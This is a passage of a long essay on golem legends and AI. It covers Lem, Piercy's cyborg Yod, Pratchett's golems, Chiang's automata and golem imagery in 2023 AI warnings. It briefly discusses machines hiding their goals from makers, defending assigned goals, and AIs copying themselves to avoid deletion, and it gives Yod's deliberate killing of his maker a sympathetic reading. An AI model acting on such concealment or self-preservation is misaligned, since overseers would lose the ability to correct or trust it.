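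Experiments could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train several machines of increasing ability to pursue the same goal, using the same method, then repeat this with quite different goals and let each machine reconsider what it was doing. If the most capable machines all drifted towards the same interests, whether their makers had meant them for war or gardening, this would support Lem's characters. If the drift depended on the training, the training would probably be the cause. If the machines kept their goals and defended them, that would support Bostrom's second argument. His thesis about what is possible is harder to test, because one brilliant machine with a trivial goal would prove it, but no number of failures to build one would refute it.

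Researchers would also need a way to look inside the machines, because a capable one might hide its goals, as Golem did. The tests in Illinois were reassuring partly because the engineers ran them on a weaker machine. Success in keeping a machine to its assigned goal would also be dangerous, because a Golem XIV that had kept its goal would have gone on drawing up each year's plan for nuclear attack.

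## Marge Piercy's He, She and It: a weapon that is also a person

The American novelist Marge Piercy's *He, She and It* (1991), published in Britain as *Body of Glass* (1992), won the Arthur C. Clarke Award for science fiction. It alternates between the stories of a golem in Prague around 1600 and a cyborg named Yod in North America in 2059. Yod was built as a soldier but, like Lem's Golem XIV, would rather do something else. Golem XIV is too powerful for anyone to make it fight, but Yod's maker can send him to his death.

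By 2059, a few giant corporations rule most of the world, and most people live in the "Glop", a polluted sprawl of cities fought over by gangs. Some towns stay free by selling technology to the corporations. One of them is Tikva (Hebrew for "hope"), a Jewish town on the Boston hills still above the rising sea. The Shalom Center's *Marge Piercy* reprints a 1992 review with a later note on where this setting came from. In about 1965 the reviewer showed colleagues, including Piercy, fifty pages of his unfinished novel about a nuclear attack on Jerusalem and a Jewish commonwealth in New England. Years later she told him that her book had grown from his idea. His description of the draft doesn't mention a golem.

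### Joseph and Yod

Avram Stein, a scientist in Tikva, builds Yod in secret because the law forbids machines that can pass for human. In an essay for the online magazine Reactor, Molly Templeton points out that Yod is really an android, since a cyborg is a person with added machine parts and Yod is entirely artificial. She thinks Piercy chose the word "cyborg" deliberately. Piercy's acknowledgements name Donna Haraway, whose "Cyborg Manifesto" of 1985 used the cyborg to attack fixed divisions between human and machine and between men and women.

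Malkah, a programmer who works on Yod with Avram, tells Yod the Prague legend in instalments, as a bedtime story. Rabbi Loew makes a golem called Joseph to protect the ghetto from Christian mobs. Rosenberg had popularised this protector in 1909 under the name Yosele, a Yiddish pet form of Joseph. But Piercy's golem can talk, and he wants to know why parents love their children and why people make promises and then break them.

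| | Joseph | Yod |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Rabbi Loew | Avram, later with Malkah |
| Whom he protects | The Prague ghetto | The free town of Tikva |
| Who teaches him | Chava, Loew's granddaughter | Shira, Malkah's granddaughter |
| Can he change himself? | No | Yes |
| What he asks for | To go on living, as a man | Citizenship |
| How he ends | Loew turns him back into clay | He blows himself up and kills Avram |

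Chava teaches Joseph to read and write. When Loew sends him out of the ghetto to spy on its enemies, the men there admire his strength, and he counts as a scholar among them because half of them can't read. Once the danger has passed, Loew decides to unmake him. Joseph protests, "I fought for you! I saved you!" but Loew does it anyway. The Talmud's Rabbi Zeira also returned an artificial man to dust, but that man couldn't speak and so couldn't object.

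### How Yod was made

Yod, Avram's tenth attempt, shares his name with the tenth letter of the Hebrew alphabet. Some of the earlier cyborgs were too stupid to be useful, and others were extremely violent. Templeton attributes the violence to the shock of becoming conscious all at once, which Yod remembers as terrifying. Göksu (2019), in *A Feminist Subversion of Gender Binarism on Cyborgian Grounds*, a master's thesis on Piercy's novel and *Frankenstein*, writes that Avram disposed of all nine because they fell short of what he wanted. But in the line she quotes, Yod mentions only eight. He says he would be foolish not to fear the same fate, and that this is why he calls Avram "Father".

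Avram made Yod strong, logical and protective, and calls him "our security, our protector". Göksu says Yod also has orders, modeled on the robot laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, to destroy himself before he injures anyone. The rule presumably covers only the people he is meant to protect, because a weapon that couldn't injure anyone would be no use to Avram, and Yod kills people later in the book.

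Malkah changed the design by delaying parts of Yod's awareness so that he didn't take in everything at once. She also gave him a love of knowledge, a need for connection with other people, and the ability to reprogram himself. Kirkus Reviews' early review of *He, She, and It* describes her job as counteracting the violence of the earlier models.

Shira has lost custody of her small son to her ex-husband and has left the corporation where they both worked. Avram hires her to teach Yod to pass as human. On the second day she tries to explain metaphor with a Robert Burns poem about a rose, but Yod has never been outside the laboratory and knows roses only from their dictionary definition. She shows him her favourite rosebush, which is sixty years old. Yod, reasoning as a defence system, sees the thorns, concludes that the bush is "armed" and tears it out of the ground.

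Yod improves quickly, and he and Shira become lovers, though for a time she suspects that his feelings "might be simulacra of human emotions". When Avram's son Gadi calls him a Frankenstein's monster, Yod reads the novel and worries that Gadi is right. Shira tells him that everyone is a cyborg now. She has implants in her eyes and a socket in her skull, and Avram has an artificial heart. Her answer is kind, but it doesn't address Yod's main problem, which is that he, unlike Shira and Avram, is someone's property.

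### Citizenship and death

Yod wants a recognised place in the town and applies to its council for citizenship. Kluchin writes in *The Cyborg and the Golem* that Yod and Joseph both regard themselves as Jews and as fit to be counted in a minyan, the ten men that Jewish law traditionally requires for certain prayers. Not everyone in Tikva agrees. Shira's mother, Riva, compares the love affair to one with a sex toy, and people discuss Yod in front of him as if he were furniture.

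Before the council decides, Shira's former employer demands that Tikva hand Yod over. Avram sends him on a mission that he isn't meant to survive, confident that he can build another from his notes. Yod goes, but first he fills the laboratory with explosives, so that his destruction also kills Avram and burns the records. "I want there to be no more weapons like me," he writes to Shira. He says a weapon shouldn't be able to suffer for what it does or form strong attachments. He can't understand why anyone would want to be a soldier, but he says people can at least sometimes refuse, while he had no choice.

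That is only partly true. Yod couldn't refuse the mission, but nobody ordered him to kill Avram, his maker. Göksu quotes the critic Annalee Newitz, who says that Yod's programming "tragically supersedes all desire". The laboratory explosion counts against this, and Göksu herself treats it as the moment when Yod takes over the power to decide who lives. Yod kills Avram deliberately, unlike Elijah of Chelm's golem, which crushed its maker by accident.

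Shira later finds copies of the notes. At first she plans to build Yod again, but she decides to respect his wishes and destroys the copies. His message was about weapons, and a second Yod wouldn't have had to fight, because Shira wanted her lover back. But she would still have been making a person for a role she had chosen, and he might not have wanted it.

### Should anyone own such a weapon?

Yod's message could support two conclusions. One is that nobody should turn a person into a weapon. The other is that nobody should give a weapon feelings, which would leave someone like Avram free to build an eleventh cyborg that regretted nothing. To rule out this second option, one needs a longer argument, which can be put together from the events of the novel:

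1. Effective defence needs judgement.
2. Judgement of this kind needs something like a person.
3. Nobody should own a person or make one as a weapon.

If all three premises are true, Tikva can't rightly own an effective defender.

The rosebush supports the first premise, since a guard that attacks anything sharp is a danger to the people it guards. But the judgement doesn't have to be inside the weapon, because a soldier with a rifle can judge for himself and refuse to fire. Relying on a person works less well when an attack happens too fast for a person to follow. In the novel, the corporation attacks Malkah's mind while she is working in the computer network, and Yod stops it. So the premise is plausible for some kinds of defence but not others.

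A critic would do best to deny the second premise. The cyborgs built without Malkah's help failed and the one with an emotional side succeeded, but Malkah changed several things at once, so the emotional side may not explain the difference. If sudden consciousness caused the violence, delaying it might have been enough, and a calm machine with no attachments might have guarded the town well. The plot is also weak evidence because a novelist decides which inventions work. Real chatbots can now explain what Burns meant by comparing his love to a rose, a skill Shira thought Yod needed to sound human, but that doesn't make them people.

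A defender of the premise could reply that explaining a poem is much easier than deciding whom to kill. Wiener's war-game machine might sacrifice its own side because its makers had left survival out of the definition of victory. Someone who cared about the town wouldn't need to be told that its survival mattered. This is a good reason to want a guard that gives weight to what happens to people. It may be possible to build such a guard without making it able to suffer, but nobody knows, and an owner who wrongly assumes the guard can't suffer will have a slave.

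Avram could accept the third premise and deny that Yod is a person. A more interesting critic would agree that nobody may own a person but question whether it is wrong to make one as a weapon. States conscript soldiers, and many communities bring up children to defend them. Piercy's character Nili also makes this part of the premise hard to maintain. She comes from a secret community of survivors in the ruins of Israel and is a genetically engineered warrior and assassin with built-in sensors and very fast reflexes. Yet Kluchin reports that the characters who outlive Yod, including Shira, consider Nili the right way to combine human and machine and see the attempt to build an artificial person as hubris.

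If they are right, designing Yod to fight can't be the only wrong done to him. The more important difference is that nobody owns Nili, so she can choose her own battles. The third premise is much easier to defend if it is only about ownership, and that version is enough to condemn what Avram did.

### The makers' responsibility

Kirkus Reviews called the parallel between the cyborg and the golem "contrived", though it found the love story gripping. Scholars have taken the parallel more seriously. In an essay she wrote as an undergraduate, Kluchin says that Joseph and Yod both struggle to be moral and emotional men when others expect them to be weapons, and that they often seem more human than the people around them. Haraway had written that a cyborg is not made of mud and can't dream of returning to dust, but Malkah gives Yod an ancestor made of clay. Kluchin argues that reworking old stories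 in this way is more useful than rejecting them.

Templeton describes the story as both a lesson and a warning for Yod about living at the mercy of one's maker. Göksu cites Debra Benita Shaw's view that the tale and the social skills Malkah gives Yod let him see himself as a member of the community and keep him from the violence of his predecessors. But Göksu also thinks that the fate of Joseph, who pleaded with his maker in vain, frightens Yod and feeds his desire for revenge.

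Shaw's reading has to allow for the people Yod kills. One of them is Josh, Shira's ex-husband, who dies when Yod and Shira go to take back her son by force. Gelbin describes Yod as developing from a perfect fighting machine into a perfect lover and surrogate father, but Yod killed the boy's real father. Shira, like Avram, therefore uses Yod as a weapon, though she loves Yod and he wants to help her.

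Göksu puts most of the blame on Avram, who sees Yod as a replaceable tool, and contrasts his coldness with Malkah's care. Gelbin, writing about several stories of artificial beings, attributes their bleakness partly to people's refusal to treat their creations with empathy and as equals. Both criticisms are fair to Avram. But Malkah's care also created a problem, because she gave Yod a need for attachment when Avram intended to use him in war. This made Yod safer for the town but gave him more to lose. She may still have been right, since without her he might have been as frightened and violent as the earlier cyborgs. It would have been better if his makers had settled, before switching him on, whether he could refuse to fight.

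Jayne Glover, as Göksu reports, views Yod more critically, as "a symbol of hierarchical gender structures" rather than an escape from them. Her reading is easy to understand, since Avram supplies the strength and logic, Malkah supplies the feelings, and the result is a male soldier. Templeton answers a similar objection by arguing that Piercy is showing what society teaches men and women, not what they are by nature, and that Yod receives both kinds of teaching. The Shalom Center goes further and suggests that this mixture may make Yod the only fully human creature in the book. But the mixture doesn't free him from the hierarchy, since he still belongs to Avram.

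In *Woman on the Edge of a Genre*, Booker (1994) reads Piercy's move from her earlier *Woman on the Edge of Time* to this novel as a sign that feminist fiction was increasingly mixing utopian and dystopian moods. Tikva has both, since it governs itself by town meeting and resists corporations that treat people as property, but hasn't decided whether Yod is a citizen when his owner sends him to die for the town.

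## Rewriting a golem's instructions in fiction: Davidson, Pratchett and Chiang

In most versions of the legend, the writing on a golem only starts and stops it. Three later works of fiction, by Davidson, Pratchett and Chiang, treat the writing as a program, so changing the words changes what the golem does. Control over a golem in these stories depends largely on who may write its words. Piercy's Yod, by contrast, can reprogram himself but still belongs to Avram.

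### An android on the porch

"The Golem", by the American writer Avram Davidson, appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in March 1955. A grey-faced stranger sits down on the porch of an elderly Jewish couple, Mr. and Mrs. Gumbeiner, and tries to tell them that he isn't human and that mankind is doomed, but they keep interrupting him. SF Encyclopedia describes the visitor as a "megalomaniac Android".

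The android cites *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* to show that war between androids and humans is inevitable, and Mr. Gumbeiner remembers a Frankenstein who sold soda water. When the android is rude to Mrs. Gumbeiner, her husband hits him and cracks his head open, revealing springs and wires. Mr. Gumbeiner realises that the android is a golem. He repairs it, puts the holy letters on its forehead and warns it that he will wipe them off if it disobeys. Classics of Science Fiction's *The Golem by Avram Davidson* (2023) quotes the closing lines, which describe the sound of a lawnmower in the quiet street.

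A blog review, also called *The Golem by Avram Davidson* (2015), describes the story as the old struggle between myth and the "so called clear eyed scientific temperament". The story certainly favors myth, since a professor built the menace and old Mr. Gumbeiner makes it useful by remembering a legend. But he also has to mend the wiring, so he needs some of the professor's methods.

Davidson's five-page story ends without saying what happens to the android's plans. The letters may replace them, in which case the threat is unnecessary. But if the golem obeys because of the threat, it still wants to go on existing, and it has a reason to keep its forehead out of Mr. Gumbeiner's reach.

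### Too many commands

Pratchett (1996) makes the idea of a program more explicit in *Feet of Clay*, a comic fantasy novel from his Discworld series. Golems in the city of Ankh-Morpork are mute clay workers who write on slates, and each has a paper of instructions, called a chem, inside its head. One instruction is "GOLEM MUST HAVE A MASTER." The L-Space Web's *APF Chapter 3* gives the novel's working title as *Words in the Head*.

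Pratchett's golems can't disobey, but they can protest by obeying too much. A factory owner early in the novel has heard of golems "going mad and making too many things". Such overwork can be a protest like that of employees who follow every rule so exactly that nothing gets done. To the owner, it would look the same as the literal-mindedness Wiener warned about, in which a machine told to make bottles makes far too many. To tell the two apart, he could try giving the golem a day off. A protesting golem might then make fewer things, whereas a merely literal one would return to work and carry on as before.

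A group of golems decide to make themselves a king. According to Wikipedia's *Feet of Clay (novel)*, they bake him partly from their own clay. They fill his head with noble commands, such as to bring peace and justice, rule them wisely and teach them freedom. Since even a king must have a master, they sell him to the factory owner. The king, Meshugah (Yiddish for "crazy"), goes mad and kills people.

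L-Space Wiki's *Book:Feet of Clay* mentions dozens of chems in the king's head. Any two can conflict, even though each may be reasonable by itself. A set of *n* commands contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 12 commands give 66 possible conflicts and 36 give 630.

Taking a vote among the commands wouldn't always help. Suppose the king has to deal with a man who works his golems day and night. The king can leave him alone, fine him or seize his factory, and three of the commands rank these choices as follows.

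| Command | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Leave him alone | Fine him | Seize the factory |
| Do justice | Fine him | Seize the factory | Leave him alone |
| Free the golems | Seize the factory | Leave him alone | Fine him, since he would work them harder to pay |

Leaving him alone ranks above fining him under two of the three commands, fining him ranks above seizing the factory under two, and seizing the factory ranks above leaving him alone under two. Whatever the king does, another option ranks higher under a majority of his commands. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who found it in elections.

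The golems could have avoided this by ranking the commands. Readers in the forum thread *SPOILERS Feet of Clay Discussion* compare the chem with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, in which each law applies only when it doesn't conflict with the ones before it. A king who put peace first would leave the man alone, but he would consider justice and freedom only when his choice made no difference to peace. The golems could instead have given each command a weight, as Samuel's checkers program did with mobility and pieces. This would have been harder than asking for both peace and justice, because they would have had to decide how much injustice to accept for the sake of peace.

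A golem with impossible orders might simply stop working, so conflict between the orders doesn't fully explain the murders. The king's victims include the old priest Father Tubelcek and a museum curator, both of whom had helped to make him. The curator's ghost complains of ingratitude "after the help I gave them with the oven". When an accomplice assures the worried factory owner that a golem can't disobey the words in its head, the owner replies, "Yeah, but *which* words?" Wikipedia notes that murder violates the golems' most basic instructions, so the king either never received the rule against it or had so many other rules that it no longer restrained him.

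### Dorfl's receipt

The king's makers send one of their number, a golem called Dorfl, to confess falsely to the murders. In the forum thread *Feet of Clay Terry Pratchett (open spoilers)*, a reader recalls the scene in which people are about to smash him. Dorfl points out that he is worth 530 dollars, and when someone accuses golems of caring only about money, he answers that money is all you can think about "when all you have is a price".

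Carrot, a captain in the city's police force, frees Dorfl by giving him a receipt for himself. A golem must have a master, but this time a literal reading of that rule helps the golem, because it lets Dorfl be his own master. In programming terms, Carrot can leave the rule unchanged and replace one value in it, the name of Dorfl's owner, with Dorfl's name.

Dorfl and Carrot then fight the king in the factory. Dorfl loses his chem, which should leave him as lifeless clay, but he communicates one more message: "WORDS IN THE HEART CANNOT BE TAKEN." After he dies, his friends bake him again and give him a voice, which artificial men had typically lacked since Rava's in the Talmud, and he joins the police.

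The message implies that some of Dorfl's values don't depend on a written command, though they may have come from one. After years of being forbidden to kill, he might have come to care about the people the rule protected. A child can change in the same way after first keeping a rule only because a parent insists. Similarly, developers shape most of a language model's behaviour by training it, not by writing commands.

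The fight is a rough test of this idea, since Dorfl acts on his values after the paper is gone. But if nobody can remove the words in a golem's heart, nobody can correct them either, and a cruel golem would be as hard to change as Dorfl. Carrot couldn't read Dorfl's heart before freeing him, so he judged Dorfl by what he had done, which worked because Dorfl wasn't pretending.

### Names as code

Dorfl's chem is in ordinary language, so anyone who can read it can understand his instructions. The names in Ted Chiang's *Seventy-Two Letters* (2000) are much harder to read. The novella is set in an imagined Victorian England whose industry runs on automata, bodies of clay or metal that move when someone inserts a slip of parchment. Each slip carries a name of seventy-two Hebrew letters in twelve rows of six. Nomenclators, the engineers who write the names, study *Sefer Yetzirah* and Eleazar of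 Worms at university.

A nomenclator starts with epithets, strings of letters that each stand for one trait or ability, and merges them into a name that looks random. Programmers similarly compile readable source code into machine instructions. Nomenclators can also break a name back down into epithets, but these may differ from the ones that went into it. Likewise, software that tries to recover source code from a compiled program may produce code that works but isn't what the programmer wrote.

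Nomenclators can't find a useful name by trial and error, because twenty-two letters in seventy-two places give 22⁷², or about 4.5 × 10⁹⁶, possible names, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. They therefore build on names that already work.

A name also needs a suitable body. As a boy, the hero, Robert Stratton, has a clay doll whose name makes it only walk forward, even into a wall. This name works in almost any two-legged figure. The name of his porcelain horse lets it obey commands and avoid obstacles, but the name doesn't work in any body he makes himself, because he can't smooth over the seams.

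The trade in names resembles the software industry. Firms patent names and lock them inside the automata. At Coade Manufactory, where Stratton works, the keys are in a safe that takes two managers to open. When an improved name comes out for a household model, owners bring their machines in for an update. An anarchist pamphlet asks whether people will control names or be controlled by them.

### Automata that make automata

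Stratton invents a name that gives an automaton working fingers, and trains the automaton to assemble the moulds from which the factory casts others. He wants to make engines so cheap that a weaver's family can run a loom at home and keep its children out of the mills. Harold Willoughby, a master sculptor, objects that the machine will put trained men out of work and that apprentices won't learn a craft by watching machines. He also thinks automata that make automata are "ripe for calamity", and mentions Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice.

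Strange Horizons calls Chiang's automata "silent, insensate laborers". Nobody in the story needs to free them, so the quarrel is about human workers. Stratton points out that Willoughby wants to keep the status that weavers have already lost. This fairly answers Willoughby's pride, but not his question about how the sculptors will feed their families. Stratton says the machines will do only rote tasks, yet journeymen do many of those tasks for a living. Willoughby suggests shorter hours and better conditions in the mills, which would help the children without putting any sculptor out of work, though Parliament would have to be willing to pass the reforms.

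Both sides soon turn from argument to coercion. Willoughby forbids his journeymen to help Stratton and calls for a strike. The Royal Society, which wants Stratton's name for a secret project, stops the strike by threatening to expose union leaders involved in pirating names. Willoughby then contacts an assassin. The assassin kills Benjamin Roth, a kabbalist looking for Stratton's notes, and corners Stratton in a storeroom.

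Stratton escapes for a few minutes by changing a program. The only automaton that can help him is a porter, which obeys anyone. When the assassin tells it to get out of the way, it starts to move, which would get Stratton killed. Stratton pulls out its name and puts in the one from his childhood doll. The porter can no longer understand orders, so it marches against the door and holds it shut while the assassin shouts "Stop!" The assassin can't reach the paper with the name on it, so he sets the porter's head on fire until the letters burn.

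### The name that copies itself

Stratton's automaton can't reproduce, although Willoughby thinks it can. It can cast a body, but it can't write the name that would bring the body to life. Roth had found an epithet that makes an automaton write out its own name and nothing else. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. An automaton with both Stratton's and Roth's epithets could cast a copy of itself, write the name and insert it. The copy would still need a person to train it in casting, because automata can't speak. Wiener's reproducing machines also needed people, to build the parts in advance.

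The Royal Society's secret project concerns human reproduction. In Chiang's world, every sperm contains a tiny ready-made person, who contains the next generation, and so on. Scientists have discovered that the human line runs out within five generations. The project's nomenclators hope to find a name that will make an unfertilised egg grow into a child. Sons conceived in this way would be sterile, so each generation would need a doctor to impress the name again. Lord Fieldhurst, who directs the project, intends to use this dependence to limit the number of children the poor can have.

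Stratton and his old teacher Nicholas Ashbourne secretly look for a name that would produce fertile sons, though the sons of those sons would again be sterile. Ashbourne thinks even this is ambitious. Each extra generation makes the task harder, because the name has to build a body with more bodies inside it. Roth's notebook gives Stratton a better idea. If the name describes both the human body and itself, a man's sperm can carry a copy of the name instead of a tiny person, and that copy can start the next child. The name stays the same length however many generations follow. DNA works in roughly the same way, and this method would put reproduction beyond Fieldhurst's control. The story ends as Stratton begins to work out the letters, so readers never learn whether he succeeds.

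### Who can change the words

| Creature | Who writes its words | Who can change them later | Can it write its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's android | Mr. Gumbeiner | Mr. Gumbeiner | No |
| Pratchett's king | His makers | Anyone who can overpower him | No |
| Dorfl | His makers, then Carrot | Anyone can take the chem, but not the "words in the heart" | In effect, yes |
| Chiang's automata | Nomenclators | Whoever has the key | With Roth's epithet, it can copy its name but not revise it |
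| The people Stratton plans | Stratton | Nobody | They can pass on the name but not revise it |

The children Stratton hopes for would inherit a name he wrote rather than choose their own, but its letters would only give them human bodies and abilities, and they would decide for themselves how to live. Pratchett makes a similar distinction when Father Tubelcek is dying. A golem places a paper between his lips, apparently hoping that words will keep him alive as they would a golem. Tubelcek mumbles, "We don't work like that", and starts to explain that people make their own, but he dies before finishing the last word.

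Whether it is good that someone can change the words depends on who that person is. Mr. Gumbeiner uses the power to get his lawn mown, and Fieldhurst would use it to decide who may have children. Stratton's answer to Fieldhurst is to let the name spread to millions of people before any government knows what it does. But a mistake in the name would spread too, and removing the name can't undo its effect on an egg. Ashbourne is reassured that an egg won't develop unless the name closely matches the species. But this check has already missed a serious fault, since the male frogs in his first successful trials looked normal as adults but were sterile.

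## Golem imagery in public warnings about generative AI since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a few months, golems began to appear in warnings about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. Most people who invoked the golem were urging a course of action. Some wanted to slow the technology down, some wanted people to think harder before adopting it, and others wanted to go ahead with confidence.

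The best-known example is "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave on 9 March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, and had been behind *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media. In a later interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris recalled that they had interviewed a hundred leading people in AI that January and turned what they heard into a presentation for audiences in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

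### "Gollem-class" AI

Raskin told the audience that AI had changed in 2017 with the transformer, a design for neural networks. Until then, researchers in speech, images and robotics used different methods and could hardly read each other's papers. With transformers, they could treat almost anything as a language. They cut an image or a sound into pieces, put the pieces in a row, and trained a model to predict the missing ones. An advance in one field could help all the others.

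Raskin said these systems had no agreed name, so he and Harris made one up. The chapter list for the recording, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), gives it as "Generative Large Language Multi-Modal Model", or GLLMM, which becomes "Gollem" with a couple of vowels added. The double *l* makes it look a little like Tolkien's Gollum.

Harris then explained why the name suited them. In Jewish folklore, he said, inanimate things gain "an emergent capacity that you didn't bake into the inanimate clay". He added that he wasn't saying the systems had minds or goals of their own. He and Raskin said that as models grew, for example, they suddenly became able to do arithmetic, or to answer questions in Persian after learning to answer them only in English. On tests of working out what someone else was thinking, models performed at the level of a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost a nine-year-old that November.

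The legend supports this only in part. Elijah of Chelm's golem grew stronger than he had planned, but it didn't learn to do anything new. People usually noticed that golems couldn't speak, and speech is the ability language models most obviously have.

The way researchers score models can also make steady gains look sudden. Suppose a model does sums whose answers have five digits, and researchers mark an answer right only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, its score is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit the score is 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 77. Marking each digit separately would have shown the steady improvement. This may not explain all of the examples, and it does not address a simpler point in the talk, that companies were releasing models before anyone knew everything they could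 do. 100 million people already had access to ChatGPT before users found out that it was good at chemistry.

Harris and Raskin compared this with social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI. Engineers had told their systems to maximise engagement, and the unintended results included addiction and polarisation. By the time people noticed, politics, journalism and teenagers' friendships depended on the platforms, which made the platforms hard to change. Harris called this "entanglement" and wanted to act before it happened again.

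Some of the warnings were more careful than others. Raskin had posed as a 13-year-old on Snapchat and told its new chatbot about a planned trip with someone 18 years older. The chatbot's replies were encouraging and included no warning, so this simple test showed a real fault. The claim that "2024 will be the last human election" is much harder to assess. Raskin explained that people would still stand for office, but that whoever had more computing power would win. He didn't say how to distinguish this from an ordinary victory by the richer campaign.

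They wanted companies to slow down the public release of large language models, though not research on them, and to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. They also passed on proposals from others that developers should know who their customers are and should be liable for the damage if a model leaks and someone misuses it. They hoped for a televised discussion like the one that followed *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In a later conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin said they had been asking for a "Day After" for AI ever since.

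None of these proposals depends on the golem. The name served mainly to replace "stochastic parrot", critics' nickname for a language model that strings words together without understanding them. Raskin thought the parrot nickname made the systems sound less capable than they were.

"Gollem" has the opposite fault. *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt, objects that the word turns software into a monster and so exaggerates what the software can do. Harris had said explicitly that he didn't mean this. But later in the talk the "gollems" are said to have "silently taught themselves" chemistry, and Raskin asks how to feed one that has run out of data. An audience that hears this for an hour will probably forget the disclaimer.

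### The statistic about extinction

Weiss-Blatt's more serious complaint is about Harris's claim, near the start of the talk, that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. Techdirt calls the claim false. Harris followed it by asking the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

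The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 per cent, answered at least part of the survey. Each person saw only some of the questions. One random group gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group gave a median probability of 10 per cent that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would have the same result.

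According to Techdirt, 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second. It also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who counted only 81 people giving 10 per cent or more. But 81 is half of 162, so Harris reported the answers to the second question correctly. However, he failed to mention that the question also covered disempowerment, which might leave everyone alive. He also chose the question with the higher median. The two medians are hard to reconcile, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be random variation between the two groups, or that people find a specific story easier to believe.

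Weiss-Blatt thinks it absurd to stretch 81 people into half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members. This is the weaker part of her case, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mostly on its own size, not on the size of the population. For 162 people divided evenly, the usual margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. The real difficulty is that 83 per cent of the researchers didn't reply. If only a quarter of those would have given 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone contacted would be:

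0.17 × 50% + 0.83 × 25% ≈ 29%

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues that such a large bias is unlikely. The invitations didn't mention risk, and few people who started the survey dropped out. In the larger survey of 2023, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very intelligent machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. This is good evidence that worried activists didn't produce the 5 per cent figure, but it doesn't support the 10 per cent figure, which in 2023 again appeared in only one version of the question.

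AI Impacts also asked, more generally, how likely it was that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2022, 48 per cent of respondents gave this at least a 10 per cent chance, so Harris's "half" did not depend on one small group. But 25 per cent gave it no chance, a figure Harris did not mention.

The plane is a poor comparison in any case. Aircraft engineers can draw on test data and accident records, but no such record exists for advanced AI systems, and most of the researchers hadn't built the models Harris was worried about. Grace says the forecasts are rough estimates that call for more investigation. Many researchers do take the danger seriously, which is worth knowing, and Harris could have said so without the comparison.

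He also used the number in a talk about a different subject. Both speakers said they were not there to discuss an "AGI apocalypse", in which AI becomes smarter than people and grants a wish in some deadly way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks. The speakers asked for slower releases because of scams, fake voices and manipulation, which would be good reasons even if there were no risk of extinction.

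### Growth and the forgotten slip

Other writers since 2023 have mostly returned to older stories about golems that become uncontrollable. In February 2026 The Jewish Press used Jacob Emden's version of the golem of Chelm story to criticise Modern Orthodox Jews for adopting AI too eagerly. Teachers had made pictures of themselves studying with sages of the past, and rabbis were proudly using chatbots to translate holy books and prepare lessons. The writer didn't object to all of this, but thought community leaders had endorsed it by example without asking whether it did harm.

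This version of the comparison likens the golem's growth to people's growing dependence on AI. The writer calls generative AI "a fancy random number generator" and doesn't expect it to develop hidden powers, but warns that once the AI golem is too big, it will take "a great and painful effort to put up guardrails". This is close to what Harris meant by entanglement, and it makes good use of Emden's story, in which Elijah acts too late to escape injury.

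An article in The Jewish Press calls for a public Jewish ethic of AI. Its questions include whether a chatbot spares students the toil that gives Torah study its value, whether it will undercut the rabbis who decide questions of Jewish law, and whether Jews should use a tool built on other people's writings without permission. The last question has little to do with growth, because if taking someone's work is wrong, it is wrong from the start. According to the writer, the charedi (strictly Orthodox) community had announced a public fast day and a complete ban on AI applications the month before. The writer thinks a ban wouldn't work among Modern Orthodox Jews, but credits the charedim with asking the questions.

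In September, Népszava (2026), a Hungarian newspaper, retold the Prague story of the forgotten slip of paper and asked whether scientists, company heads, politicians and generals, who are far less saintly than Rabbi Loew, could restrain an AI golem if they had to. The writer doubts it, because the pursuit of profit and power has no limits and companies are already building huge data centres with their own gas-fired power stations.

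The forgotten slip doesn't illustrate this very well, because Rabbi Loew was careless and ran to put things right as soon as he knew. The writer fears people who knowingly leave the slip in because the golem earns them money. He has a better example in another book by Karel Čapek, *War with the Newts* (1936), in which people keep developing a profitable workforce of intelligent newts, despite warnings, until humanity is lost.

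The article also includes evidence against its own pessimism. It accepts that earlier inventions such as trains and cars frightened people, and that safety rules now govern them. Those rules passed even though businesses wanted to make money, so business greed alone doesn't show that AI will escape control. The article's stronger argument is that efforts at restraint are slow and full of contradictions, while AI systems are improving very fast.

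*AI and the Golem* (2025), on the Jewish educational website Aish, compares the golem that keeps growing to AI systems that copy themselves to avoid deletion, and the golem that turns violent to an AI whose priorities differ from ours. It also compares the golem that takes orders too literally to the imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into them.

The first pairing is loose because the Chelm golem grows but never makes a second golem. The other two overlap because the paperclip machine is a standard example of an AI whose priorities differ from ours. Aish concludes that folklore identified these dangers centuries before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. That is true of the danger of growth but much less true of the danger of literal obedience.

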